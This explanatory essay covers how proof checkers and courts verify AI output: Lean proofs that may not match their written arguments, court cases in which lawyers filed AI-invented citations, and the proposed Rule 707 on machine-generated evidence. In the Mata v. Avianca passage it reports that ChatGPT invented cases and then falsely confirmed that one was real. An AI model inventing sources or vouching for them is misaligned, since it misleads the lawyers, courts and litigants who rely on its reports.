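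A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every bridge of a certain type can carry a lorry, but mistypes the definition so that the bridge must be both longer than 20 metres and shorter than 10. No such bridge exists, so the statement is logically true, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it even though the proof doesn't show that any real bridge can carry a lorry.

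*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes finding a Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem from faithfully translating a whole written text, including its argument, two tasks that people tend to confuse. A model that succeeds at the first may have proved the theorem in a different way, and then the Lean proof does not show whether the written one is right. The paper shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof.

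That doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, as long as its formal statement is correct, but it matters to a reader who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore translate every possible text correctly, though a particular theorem may still be translated correctly.

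Proof checkers therefore greatly reduce human checking but don't eliminate it. A mathematician who wants to rely on the classification needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, not all 43.1 million lines. That still takes expertise, because the statement has to describe several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. Other fields benefit less, since Lean could verify the algebra in a medical paper, for example, but not whether the patients took their tablets.

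### Invented cases in court

AI models sometimes invent court decisions. This common error should be very easy to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a case exists, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do so.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find these decisions and told the court, which fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes, but this was not an independent check because ChatGPT had supplied the case in the first place.

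But opposing lawyers often fail to notice invented quotations and cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in a lawyer's opening brief were invented. It fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not noticed the fabrications. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge overseeing part of a lawsuit was at first persuaded by a brief, then looked up its cases to learn more and found that some did not exist.

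Court judges also miss invented citations. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in Georgia, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two invented cases, and the trial judge signed it. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the appeal court threw out the order.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that dealt with material invented by AI, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. The main entries list who filed the material, what the AI system invented and what penalty followed. They don't list who noticed the problem first, so the database can't easily be used to count how often opponents and judges each caught it. In individual cases, each has sometimes caught what the other missed.

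The database also can't show how often the court and the opponent both miss an invented citation, because a case enters it only after someone has noticed. To estimate the detection rate, researchers could take a random sample of filings, look up every citation, and count the invented ones that both missed. Penalties don't measure success either, because a growing list of fines may mean that courts are checking more carefully, or only that more lawyers are using models.

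### A reliability test in place of a witness

A court can't check a program's analysis of evidence by looking it up, as it can with a citation. Suppose a prosecutor offers a printout in which image-recognition software matches a blurred face to the defendant. If a human expert gave that opinion, the judge would first decide whether the expert's method was reliable, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and the defence could then cross-examine the expert. If the prosecutor offers only the printout, there is nobody to question. American courts have often held that a machine's raw output is not a witness's statement, so the defendant may not have the right to confront an analyst, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Melendez-Diaz*.

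The proposed Rule 707 would address this gap. It covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a person testified to it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements: it must help the jury or judge decide the case, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments."

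The federal courts' advisory committee on evidence published the draft rule in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The Justice Department's representative on the committee voted against publishing it. The rule is not in force, so there is no evidence yet about whether it would make verdicts more accurate. It could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, if the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress does not block it.

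Under the rule, a judge would assess a method, instead of a jury assessing a witness's answers. That suits a machine in some ways, because a program has no memory of the event and no fear of perjury, and a jury can learn little from the way it answers. Its error rate on similar images is much more useful. The committee's draft explanation accordingly suggests asking whether the training data were representative and whether anyone has validated the program in circumstances like those of the case.

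The judge may still lack the expertise to assess the answers, and the side offering the evidence will present its program in the best light. According to the draft explanation, the rule is not meant to encourage parties to replace experts with machines, but a party with a weak expert might be tempted to do so. The defence could best challenge the match by running the software on blurred pictures of people whose identity is known. It would need access to the software, which the rule's text does not require the other side to provide.
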